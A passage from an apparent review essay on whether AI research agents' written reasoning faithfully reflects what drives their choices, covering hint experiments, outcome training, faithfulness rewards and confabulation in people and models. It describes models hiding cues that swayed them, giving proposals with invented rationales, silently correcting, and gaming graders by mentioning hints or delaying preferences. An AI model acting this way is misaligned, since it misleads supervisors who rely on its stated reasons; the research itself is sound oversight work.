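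For a research agent, the invented arguments matter more than the bare letters, because a proposal normally has to include a motivation. Suppose an agent learns from its prompt that the head of the laboratory likes citation tools. It might write in its trace, "She favours the tools, so I'll propose those," but write in the proposal that the tools will give a measurable result sooner. A supervisor who read both would know to discount the reason in the proposal. If she read only the proposal, she would think the agent chose the tools because they promised an early result, and she might fund the work for that reason.

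Saving the reasoning traces and searching them would therefore catch some omissions that a careful reading of the proposal would miss. But companies process the reasoning of their proprietary models to varying degrees before showing it, so the original traces aren't always available. A keyword search would also miss the 11.8% of cases with no keyword in either text. Disclosure doesn't make a model harder to sway, either. DeepSeek-R1 was among the models in Young's comparison that most often disclosed what influenced them, yet it followed the professor's wrong answer on 328 of 498 questions.

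### Does silence make the reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments mislabel incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A written explanation has to compress a computation spread across many parts of the language model, so it will leave out some real influences. The model may still have used the steps it does write down.

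One study first reproduced the usual result with three small models. In at least 80% of the cases where a cue swayed the answer, the model's written reasoning didn't mention the cue. The study then tested whether the reasoning in those cases had contributed to the answer.

In one test, the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the answer changed, the reasoning had affected it. (Causal importance of reasoning, or CIR, measures the same kind of dependence.) The answer changed in more than 20% of silent cases in many settings, and in up to 72% when they repeated the test on larger models. In another test, they altered the model itself to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For the smallest model, at least half of the reasoning chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

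A third test separates two routes by which a cue can reach the answer. It might act directly, or it might change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Write P(question, reasoning) for the probability that the model gives the cue's answer when it has that question and that reasoning in front of it. Then:

direct effect = P(question with cue, original reasoning) − P(original question, original reasoning)

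indirect effect = P(original question, reasoning written under the cue) − P(original question, original reasoning)

With the professor as the cue, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. Reasoning that a model wrote with the professor in the question still pushed it towards the professor's answer after the researchers removed him, even though the reasoning never mentioned him. *Thought Branches* (2025) offers one possible explanation: a cue may introduce a subtle bias that builds up mostly silently as the model reasons.

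Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether models would mention the cue if they had more chances. They sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* swayed responses would name the cue:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here *n* is the number of swayed responses, *c* is the number of those that name the cue, and C counts the ways of choosing *k* responses. With the professor cue and 16 responses, the value reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, but stayed below 0.5 for the two small Llama models. With cues in metadata or visual markers, extra responses barely raised the value for any of the three. For Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, extra responses raised it with all three types of cue.

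This supports the objection less than it seems to. Suppose all 128 responses are swayed and only 8 of them name the professor. A single response then has a 6% chance of naming him, but faithful@16 is about 67%. The high figure shows that the model can produce an explanation that names the cue. But a supervisor usually reads one proposal, so the relevant figure for her is 6%. In reply to a similar worry, Zaman and Srivastava argue that if mentions were random luck, extra responses should have helped about equally with every type of cue. That is a fair point about what the model can do, but it doesn't make the one proposal she reads any more informative.

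Their evidence is also limited because most of it comes from models with three to eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The language model that judged whether reasoning named the cue was also unreliable. Only 36% of the cases it flagged did name the cue, and it found only 31% of the cases that did. The researchers' conclusions held when they repeated the first two tests on reasoning that contained none of the cue's words.

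The objection shows that, contrary to a common inference, omitting the cue doesn't prove that the written reasoning played no part in the answer. Zaman and Srivastava claim no more than this, and they say explicitly that some chains of thought may be unfaithful. But the original finding still holds in a narrower form, because the explanation left out something that changed the answer. That makes it unfaithful by the causal definition, even if the rest of it is accurate.

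The indirect effect may even be a problem for a supervisor. She could check every step of the argument and find that the choice depended on it, but never learn that a cue had biased the argument.

### Signs before the first word

Some of the cue's influence may be detectable before the model writes anything. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested three open-weight models with four to eight billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with and without cues. They removed the cases where a keyword search found the cue in the reasoning. They then trained probes, which are small programs that make predictions from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). The probes used the activations from just before the reasoning began and predicted whether the model would switch to the cue's answer.

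Their AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen swayed case above a randomly chosen unswayed one, ranged from 65% to 82%. Guessing would score 50%. A narrower task was to tell, when the model had given the cue's answer, whether it would have given that answer without the cue. On this task, the early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that had read the entire reasoning. Probes that read the activations at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

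The model may have settled on its answer before the reasoning, which then only justified it. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) offers some support for this, with evidence that models trained to follow instructions often settle on an answer before writing their reasoning. But Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes might instead detect uncertainty, which would predict the switch if a model is easier to sway when it is unsure of the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin say that they don't yet know which features the probes rely on. An early lean towards the cue is also compatible with Zaman and Srivastava's result, since the reasoning could strengthen the lean.

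The comparison with GPT-5-nano matters more for supervision. When the reasoning didn't name the cue, this small model judged no better after reading all of it than the early probes did before the reasoning existed. A stronger model might do better, but reading the trace still only partly makes up for what the proposal leaves out.

### Cues in a choice of research direction

A research agent's prompt can contain similar cues. A famous author's name on a background paper could have the same effect as the Stanford professor cue. Knowing that the person scoring its proposals prefers certain methods resembles the grading cue. The agent might also choose a benchmark because it appeared often in training, but cite the benchmark's scientific value in its rationale.

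The agent's own notes may be the most important case. They resemble the cue about an earlier conversation, which had the lowest mention rate by Sonnet's judgement. An agent that works for days keeps reading its earlier decisions. It might continue with the citation tools mainly because its notes show that it chose them yesterday, but give its supervisor a new scientific argument for them.

Research choices may be easier to sway than exam answers. Mirtaheri and Belkin found that cues changed answers more often on common-sense questions than on algebra problems, and a choice between two reasonable research directions offers even less to calculate. Trehan and Chopra found that reordering research options flipped some choices, whereas moving the wrong answer to the top of the list swayed Young's models in only 186 of nearly 6,000 runs. These two studies count different things, so the comparison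 is only suggestive.

Other differences make the mention rates hard to apply to research agents. Young's cues always pointed to a wrong answer, but a cue in research can be good evidence. A famous author's interest may mean that a question matters, and a laboratory head's preference may be part of the agent's instructions. An agent that follows such a cue isn't necessarily making a mistake, although its supervisor would still want to know. A proposal also gives the agent much more room than a single-letter answer to disclose the cue, or to justify its choice without mentioning it. Mirtaheri and Belkin call for tests beyond multiple-choice questions, with less explicit forms of bias.

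Perhaps the biggest difference is that the influence on a research agent may not be in its prompt. Young's models could have quoted the sentence about the professor, but a model trained on citation counts may have acquired a preference for fashionable topics over hundreds of thousands of comparisons, which leaves no sentence in the prompt to quote. Removing a cue from the prompt wouldn't remove that preference, so a hint experiment could miss it even if the preference determined every choice the agent made.

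## Does training on outcomes weaken the link between reasons and choices, and can training restore it?

Outcome training reinforces whatever reasoning a research agent wrote before a successful choice. If writing out the cost of each option helps the agent choose, reasoning about costs will earn more reward and become more common. But if the agent can choose just as well without it, the reward doesn't depend on what it writes. The agent may keep writing about costs because its earlier training favoured that, or its reasoning may shrink to a few vague phrases.

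Researchers have tested this with puzzles, exam questions and pictures. What their results imply for research directions is an inference.

### Measuring how much the reasoning matters

Yu and colleagues used two measures to compare models before and after outcome training. The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), captures how much the answer depends on the text before it. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token and force the model to answer at once. They record the probability it gives to the answer it reached with its full reasoning, and compare the two probabilities:

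CIR = average of JS(p at the cut, p with full reasoning) over all the cuts

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. It takes the midpoint *m* of the two and averages their Kullback–Leibler divergences from it:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

Suppose a research agent writes three sentences of reasoning and picks the citation tools. To keep the calculation short, we cut its reasoning only at the end of each sentence. If the probability of picking the tools is 0.5 after the first sentence, 0.6 after the second and 0.9 after the third, the divergences from 0.9 are about 0.102, 0.063 and 0. The CIR is their average, about 0.055 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the probability is 0.9 at all three points, the CIR is 0, and the agent had in effect made its choice by the end of its first sentence.

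The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the reasoning points clearly to one answer. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning. They then ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer twice, once from the reasoning alone and once with the question as well. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. "They will give a measurable result sooner" would probably score 0, because a reader who hasn't seen the options can't tell what "they" refers to. A paragraph that compared the two options and found that only one could start this month would probably score 1, even if its facts were wrong. Yu and colleagues call SR a permissive measure because reasoning can pass with some of its steps missing.

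An agent that chooses the tools immediately and then writes a careful case for them would have a high SR and a low CIR. An agent that depends on a few cryptic notes to itself would have a low SR and a high CIR.

### What happened during outcome training

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, separately on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation, rewarding correct answers. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17, and 18 tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Where accuracy improved by less, SR usually fell.

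In one task, the model had to apply a series of operations to a grid of numbers. Its accuracy could improve while its reasoning turned into a general plan that never showed the grid changing. In an extreme case, another model, Llama 3.2-3B, wrote only "reasoning process here" as its reasoning after training on a number-placement puzzle. That phrase was the placeholder text from its instructions.

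To find out whether the models needed their reasoning, the researchers trained a second set of models to answer directly. The models trained to reason finished about 5 percentage points behind the direct-answer models on the tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, and 18 points ahead on the other tasks. This fits the mechanism well, because the reasoning lost its connection to the answer mainly on tasks where the model didn't need it.

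The 50-point threshold doesn't always hold, though. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, outcome training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Outcome training can strengthen the link between reasons and choices when success depends on working through the steps. Chen and colleagues also found a modest early improvement.

Larger models show a milder version of the decline. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, trained two 14-billion-parameter reasoning models on correctness alone. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points across four sets of reasoning problems, but when a hint changed a model's answer, the model cited it 1.8 points less often than before. One of the models, Qwen3-14B, could also reach correct answers with less of its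 reasoning, although a more accurate model would probably do better on shortened reasoning anyway.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, compared different versions of the same model. Their benchmark puts a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and lets the model continue. To count as faithful, the model's reasoning and answer must take the same position, or the model must explain the change, both with and without the planted argument. The argument must also change the position of the reasoning or the answer. By this standard, 12 open models were unfaithful on 49.7% of the questions. The comparison within model families gave these faithfulness scores:

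| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.33% | 65.87% |
| Supervised examples only | 60.05% | 61.38% |
| Outcome training only | 58.74% | not tested |
| Supervised examples, then outcome training | 46.32% | 50.93% |

Outcome training after supervised examples lowered the score by 14 points in one model family and 10 in the other. Outcome training alone barely changed MiMo's score, so the drop may depend on what the model had learned beforehand. Two families are too few to establish a rule.

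The scores also need careful reading because the benchmark's formula fails a model that openly identifies the planted flaw and keeps its original answer, as a supervisor would want. It fails because the argument changed nothing. But the most common failure was a mismatch between positions after the planted argument. In what Han and colleagues call a silent correction, a model goes along with the flawed argument and then gives the right answer without explaining why. Rewarding only answers would encourage this because the answer is right, even though the reader is left with an argument for one option and a decision for the other.

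Models that reason about pictures show a similar mismatch. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), Zhao, Shah and colleagues trained a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, on counting and spatial questions. They rewarded it for correct answers and, to a small extent, for using the right format. As training went on, accuracy generally rose, but the reasoning agreed with the answer less often. They call this agreement "faithfulness", but say that measuring it doesn't test what caused the answer. An agent could write reasoning that agrees with its choice of the citation tools and still have picked them because they came first.

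Zhao and colleagues also tested four proprietary models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and found that their reasoning agreed with their answers much more often. They conclude that the problem comes from current open training methods and isn't inherent in the task. That may be right, but the proprietary models differ from the open ones in many other ways. We therefore can't tell from results on open models how much outcome training has affected the agents that large companies sell. They also found that repeating a training run with a different random seed sometimes changed the results more than changing the training data did, so any result from a single run should be treated with caution.

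### Where research directions fit

Several features of choosing a research direction could weaken the link. One is that the reward comes late. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the general problem that an outcome reward gives nothing for any step before the last, which makes it hard to work out which steps deserve credit. An agent might write forty sentences of reasoning, pick the citation tools, spend six weeks building them and receive a single reward that also depends on how well it built them. A sentence that correctly identified the tools' main advantage would get the same credit as one that repeated the prompt.

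Developers can get faster feedback from a substitute such as citation records, but that still rewards only the verdict.

Research taste may also rely on fast pattern recognition. An experienced researcher often thinks a proposal looks promising before she can say why, and a model could learn something similar from abstracts. Even a simple pattern can be enough to do well. On Trehan and Chopra's pairs, resemblance to the project description did well at picking the right proposal. A model trained on pairs like these could learn to choose the closer match before it writes any reasoning, and then write mostly about feasibility.

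On a different judgement task, a model made better decisions after it was trained to skip reasoning. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Speaking was right only about 13% of the time. Without reasoning, the untrained model chose to speak almost every time. With reasoning, it scored 0.536 on a measure that gives both decisions equal weight. A version trained to output only the decision scored 0.620 without reasoning, but its score fell to 0.367 when the researchers made it reason first. A developer who cared only about good decisions would choose the version that gives no reasoning, which would leave a supervisor with no reasons to inspect.

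However, extra reasoning improved one model's judgements of research proposals in the TASTE benchmark, so the model may do at least some of its evaluation in the written reasoning. Parts of a research decision also resemble calculation. For example, an agent can't easily estimate how many graphics processors an experiment needs without multiplying some numbers, and reasoning that contains the multiplication probably affects the estimate. A single rationale might therefore include a processor estimate that influenced the choice alongside a paragraph about scientific importance that had no effect on it.

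We can't tell from Yu and colleagues' numbers which case is more common. Tong and colleagues' judge gained 13 percentage points from training, far below the 50 associated with reliable improvement in Yu's puzzles. But random guessing between two papers is right half the time, so a judge that starts above that level can't gain 50 points. CIR is also harder to interpret for choices between two options. If an agent is evenly split until its last word and then becomes certain, its CIR can't exceed about 0.22 nats. In the three-sentence example, the reasoning took the agent from even odds to 90%, but its CIR of 0.055 would count as low by Yu and colleagues' cut-off of 0.15. Applying the measure to research directions will require a different threshold.

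### Worked examples before outcome training

Yu and colleagues found that a small number of good examples prevented much of the decline. They took eight tasks that had ended with CIR and SR near zero and had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write solutions as if teaching a student. They trained the small model to reproduce the reasoning in these solutions, but not the answers, and then began outcome training. The approximate results at the end were:

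| Number of examples | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy was also higher with examples. It levelled off at around 30% without them and finished between roughly 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The model's answers on these tasks may not have depended on its reasoning simply because it hadn't learned to produce useful reasoning.

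These examples showed procedures that produce the answer. For instance, anyone who follows the steps for rotating a grid ends up with the rotated grid. There is no comparable procedure for choosing a research direction. A developer could collect researchers' explanations of their own choices, but those explanations may leave out what mattered. A model could also learn to write similar explanations while still choosing for other reasons.

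### Paying for reasoning that matters

Developers can also add a measure of the reasoning to the reward. Yu and colleagues did this without any worked examples:

reward = score for the answer + CIR

In a separate version, they added SR to the reward instead. Adding either measure generally improved both, and final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary outcome training. A model might raise its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the reasoning with any paraphrase of the question removed, and the gains remained. The reasoning also contained more concrete steps and explicit calculations, according to ratings by GPT-4o-mini. On tasks that the model could barely do at the start, the extra reward didn't reliably improve accuracy, since it provides no information about how to solve them.

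Sivakumaran and colleagues got a worse result when they combined the two aims. They reward a model when other models can follow its reasoning. They cut the reasoning at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and give each piece to three listener models, which continue it and answer. The model being trained earns a point each time a listener reaches the same answer as it did, correct or not. When the researchers added a reward for correctness, Qwen3-14B cited influential hints less often than the untrained model on all four sets of problems, and its accuracy fell on three of them. The correctness reward stopped improving, and the researchers conclude that the two rewards seemed to cancel each other out.

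Training for the two aims separately worked better. The researchers first rewarded agreement among the listeners. They then used supervised examples to improve correctness, training only on the words of the final answer. Compared with the original model, this raised the share of cases in which Qwen3-14B cited an influential hint by 2.5 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 1.8 points.

It isn't clear why joint rewards worked in one study and failed in the other. Yu and colleagues trained small models on one kind of puzzle at a time, while Sivakumaran and colleagues trained models that already reasoned at length and tested them on unfamiliar problems. The balance between rewarding agreement and rewarding correct answers may also have mattered. Sivakumaran and colleagues describe the two as equally weighted, but their formula as written gives up to nine points for agreement and only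 three for a correct answer.

Mendi and Bent tried a reward closer to the causal definition of faithfulness. For each decision about whether to speak, they compared the model's choice after its full reasoning with its choice when they cut the reasoning short. The reward was 0 for a wrong decision, 1 for a correct one, and 1.3 for a correct one that changed when they cut the reasoning. The trained model scored 0.549, compared with 0.520 for a model rewarded only for correct decisions and 0.536 before training. These differences were smaller than the variation between repeated training runs. The bonus was meant to make the model depend more on its reasoning, but it didn't do that either.

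The likely explanation is that disrupting the reasoning in any way pushes the model back towards speaking almost every time, as it did without reasoning. When the researchers replaced the missing part of the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, even more decisions changed than when they simply cut it. The bonus therefore rewarded the model for having a block of reasoning, whatever the block contained. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning did bring decisions closer to those the model made with all of it, which suggests the content had a modest effect. But the bonus couldn't separate this from the larger effect of disrupting the reasoning.

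The same problem could affect CIR, since Yu and colleagues also cut reasoning short without comparing the results with those from filler text. The rise in SR and in concrete steps suggests that the content of their models' reasoning improved, but some of the rise in CIR may have come from dependence on the format. For a research agent, a better comparison would replace its argument for the citation tools with an equally long passage unrelated to either option.

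Mendi and Bent identify a second obstacle for any training that, like Tong and colleagues', compares each attempt with its group's average. If the model makes the same wrong decision in every attempt in a group, no attempt is better than average, and the model learns nothing. Developers would have the same difficulty with an agent that always picks technical work over work with people. However the agent argued for its choice, the training samples would never include one in which a different argument led to a different direction.

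*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) has an aim that sounds similar but is different. It trains models to answer questions from a set of documents, and it calls a reasoning step faithful when the evidence needed for the answer supports it, whether or not the model relied on that step. When an attempt succeeds, supported steps get full credit and unsupported steps get less. When it fails, unsupported steps get the full penalty and supported steps get a smaller one. Gui and colleagues report that the rate of invented answers was on average 4.7 percentage points lower than with earlier methods, and that slightly more answers were correct.

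This training is useful, but it rewards something closer to soundness than to faithfulness in the causal sense. If an agent picked the citation tools because they came first, then defended them by citing only true results from the project, a checker of this kind would approve every step. The checker also requires a specification, in advance, of the evidence a good answer needs, and nobody knows that yet for an untested research direction.

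### Should developers grade the reasoning at all?

The case for grading the reasoning is that an outcome reward doesn't stop it from losing its connection to the choice. Results from Yu and colleagues and from Sivakumaran and colleagues show that developers can at least partly prevent this, sometimes without losing accuracy. A supervisor who has to approve months of work would also benefit from reasoning that is easier to follow and check, even if it isn't completely faithful.

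Training may fail to restore the link because a grader that reads the text can reward only what the text shows. If the grader prefers clear, confident arguments, the agent will learn to write them, even for directions it chose on other grounds. Tong and colleagues trained their idea generator by comparing finished proposals, which has this weakness. *How to Train Your Little Dragon* instead left the model's explanations out of the reward. A model penalized for stating a bad reason may also learn to stop stating it but keep acting on it.

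Han and colleagues give a small example of how a grader can miss the problem. They scored the outputs of four models with a reward for reasoning steps from Open-R1, an open project to reproduce the training of DeepSeek-R1. Outputs whose positions didn't match averaged 0.671, slightly higher than the 0.628 for outputs whose positions did. The result suggests that this reward gives little protection against inconsistency, though it doesn't show a strong preference for it, since the consistent outputs scored higher for two of the four models.

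Even when a grader rewards the right behaviour, training may improve only that behaviour. Sivakumaran and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-14B to cite the hints that changed its answers. On their hardest set of problems, it did so 71.2% of the time, up from 56.7%. But its accuracy fell, and its answers became less sensitive to mistakes that the researchers inserted into its reasoning, so it had learned to mention hints without relying more on what it wrote. A research agent trained to disclose the order of its options might likewise mention the order every time, even when it made no difference.

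The objection is weaker against rewards that depend on an intervention, because an agent can't earn them just by sounding convincing. It has to choose differently when its reasoning changes. Such rewards still need a control for content, as Mendi and Bent's experiment shows, and an agent might find other ways to earn them. It could hold back its preference until the last sentence, which would raise its CIR even if it had settled on the citation tools at the start. It would help to keep probes of the model's internal activations out of the reward, as Mendi and Bent did, so that training can't optimise the model for the test later used to check it.

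## Do models invent reasons after the fact, as people do?

A supervisor who finds no reason in an agent's logs can ask the agent why it chose the citation tools. The agent will answer after it has already made the choice, and it may invent a reason. Psychologists have studied the same problem in people for half a century, and they call a sincere but invented reason for one's own behaviour a confabulation. Their experiments help explain what language models do, although models differ from people in important ways. None of the experiments in this section, on people or models, involved choosing a research direction.

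### Stockings, shovels and photographs

The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In what looked like a consumer survey, interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position could have mattered when asked directly. The researchers found this effect by accident while trying, without success, to sway people with the smell of the garments.

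Something similar happened when Trehan and Chopra swapped the order of two research options and some models changed their choice. An agent that praises an early result is much like a shopper who praises the knit of the last pair.

Nisbett and Wilson also found people citing influences that had made no difference. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with a description of a baby's messy crib cut from some copies. The cut had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the extract's impact.

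Students who had read the shortened extract then saw the missing description and predicted how it would have affected them. Their predictions closely matched what the other students had wrongly reported. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their responses as an outsider would, using a general theory of what causes such responses rather than a memory of the process. People say a messy crib affected them because they expect such details to move readers, and they leave out a stocking's position in a row because it isn't a good reason to prefer it.

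In another of their studies, people reversed cause and effect. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, and said these had made them like him less. Most who saw the warm version found the same features attractive, so the dislike must have affected how students judged the features. A research agent would make the same mistake if it called the citation tools important because it already favoured them, then gave their importance as its reason for favouring them.

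Split-brain patients are a starker case, because the half of the brain that spoke couldn't have known the real reason. Surgeons had cut the fibres joining the two halves of these patients' brains to treat epilepsy. In a test from the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. The patient then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had seen his hand choose the shovel, but it had never seen the snow. Few people have had this operation, though, and the test can't show how often people with intact brains invent reasons this way.

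In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues tested people with intact brains. Participants looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, as Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they hadn't made. Researchers use the term "choice blindness" for this failure to notice the swap.

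### When people get their reasons right

Nisbett and Wilson were more cautious than many people who cite them. They admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would sway people proved no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been one of several causes, so a shopper who mentioned the knit could have been partly right. And the interviewers questioned shoppers only after they had chosen, so the study can't show that people would misreport their reasons even if told beforehand to watch how they decided.

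Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the supporting studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed one of those studies, they found clear evidence that people did have access to their reasons. They suggested that researchers ask when people have such access, rather than whether they do. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argued that Nisbett and Wilson's results might be due to demand characteristics, cues from which participants can guess what answer the experimenter expects.

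In 1980, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report what they are attending to while they work, for instance by thinking aloud. When asked afterwards why they did something, people may infer an answer. On this view, a supervisor should trust what an agent writes while choosing more than its answer to a later question, though hint experiments show that reasoning written before an answer also has gaps.

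*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that sceptics have misread the stocking study because they misunderstand what introspection is supposed to detect. The argument has some merit, since a shopper may accurately report that the last pair seemed better made and be wrong only about why it seemed that way.

The strongest evidence that people can know their reasons comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. In two studies the options were homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and in a third they were films. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and correlated them with the reported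 weights for each person. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. Earlier studies typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

About half of the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82, but individuals varied widely and some did worse than chance.

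To check whether participants were just applying a general theory, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate guesses about the weights. The observers did worse than the participants, with an average correlation lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So the participants knew something that an outsider with the same evidence didn't. The researchers think this was probably introspection, but they don't claim to have proved it.

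These results are compatible with the stocking study. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and every attribute they asked about was a respectable reason for liking a home or a film. People may know well how much they care about a kitchen without knowing that they favour whatever is on the right. A research agent might likewise report accurately that it values speed over novelty, as some experiments suggest models can, without recognising that the order of its options affected its choice.

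### The same swap for people and for models

Wu adapted Johansson's experiment to a task people do to help train language models. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI-written answers and picked the better one. They then had to justify some of their choices. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned, and 39 of the 50 people never objected.

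In one case, a participant chose an answer explaining why the planet Venus came to share the name "morning star" with Lucifer. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

The figure of 91% makes invented reasons look more common than they were, however. Language models sorted the 200 justifications by what they referred to, and Wu checked the results:

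| What the justification referred to | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% |
| Features of the answer the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Features of the answer the page displayed | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the 42 in the third row are clear defences of a choice the person hadn't made. The 69 in the second row suggest that people remembered something of their real choice, though they didn't object. Some of them may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Nine participants never objected to a swap but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

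Wu then ran a version of the experiment on fifteen language models from 2024 and 2025. A model first compared two answers, named the better one and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu congratulated it on preferring the answer it had rejected and asked what made that answer stronger. Wu tested each model on 200 pairs. Nine of the fifteen accepted the false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. By this measure, most of the models did far better than people.

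When models did accept a false report of their choice, the result could look just like human confabulation. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 picked response B because it steered the conversation towards practical steps, and called response A unhelpful and repetitive. Told that it had preferred A, the model wrote that A was focused and clear and that B introduced a confusing tangent. The model caught the mistake in the other 99 of the 100 cases.

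A further test suggests how the models detected the false account. Wu had them give only a letter in the first turn, with no reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false account then rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. (Wu had removed its separate chain of thought in both versions.) If the model had access to its preference apart from the text, it should have rejected the false account about as often as before. Without the reasons, only the letter B contradicted the claim "you preferred A", whereas a paragraph in favour of B would have contradicted it several times. The model seems to have detected the error by rereading the conversation, which any other reader could also have done.

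Another possible explanation is that writing out reasons makes a preference firmer, in which case the bare letters recorded weaker preferences. Wu reports that models accepted the false account more often when their preference was weak, but his measure was rough: he counted a preference as weak whenever the model had disagreed with the human label for that pair. The model may also have been going along with the user. In a separate condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider. The thirteen models with clean data gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. A model that gives in so easily may argue for an answer because someone asked it to, without being mistaken about which answer it chose.

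The abstract of Wu's paper describes the surge without saying that DeepSeek-R1 was an extreme case. Removing the reasons significantly raised acceptance in only four of the fifteen models and had the opposite effect in one. Six models caught the false account almost every time in both versions. Wu suggests that these six reread the two answers they had compared. They could also have looked at the letter, which was still there. A model could use either method to identify the answer it had picked without knowing what had driven the choice.

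The firm models reassure a supervisor only about something fairly minor. If she mistakenly congratulates an agent on choosing expert approval and it corrects her, she learns that it reads its own log accurately, but not whether the log contains the real reason.

### A choice that no earlier reason explains

Nobody can fully observe how a person makes a choice, so a real reason might always be hidden somewhere in the process. With a language model, researchers can sometimes show that no reason for the particular outcome existed before the outcome did. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, demonstrated this with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He gave the models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten.

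The models had not chosen a number before the final answer. A language model's internal state depends only on its parameters and the text so far, and the text was the same in every run, so the state couldn't have differed between a run that chose option 3 and one that chose option 7. The runs first differed when the system sampled a token for the final answer, meaning it drew one at random according to the model's probabilities.

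The models almost always kept to a choice once it was in the text. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, they gave option 8 a probability of about 99.9%. When Shkolnikov let the system sample an option and then added it to the conversation, the model's later preference matched that option about 99% of the time.

Shkolnikov also asked the models why they had chosen their option, and their explanations changed with whichever option had come up. In a comparison condition, the prompt supplied both the choice and a reason for it, that the option had an even number, and the models repeated that reason. So the models could report an earlier reason when there was one, but they also gave a reason when there wasn't. Shkolnikov gives no percentages for this result, and his automatic scoring relied on the option number that an explanation named. The experiment therefore shows little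 about what kind of reasons the models made up, but it does show that they made them up after the choice, because chance had decided which option came up.

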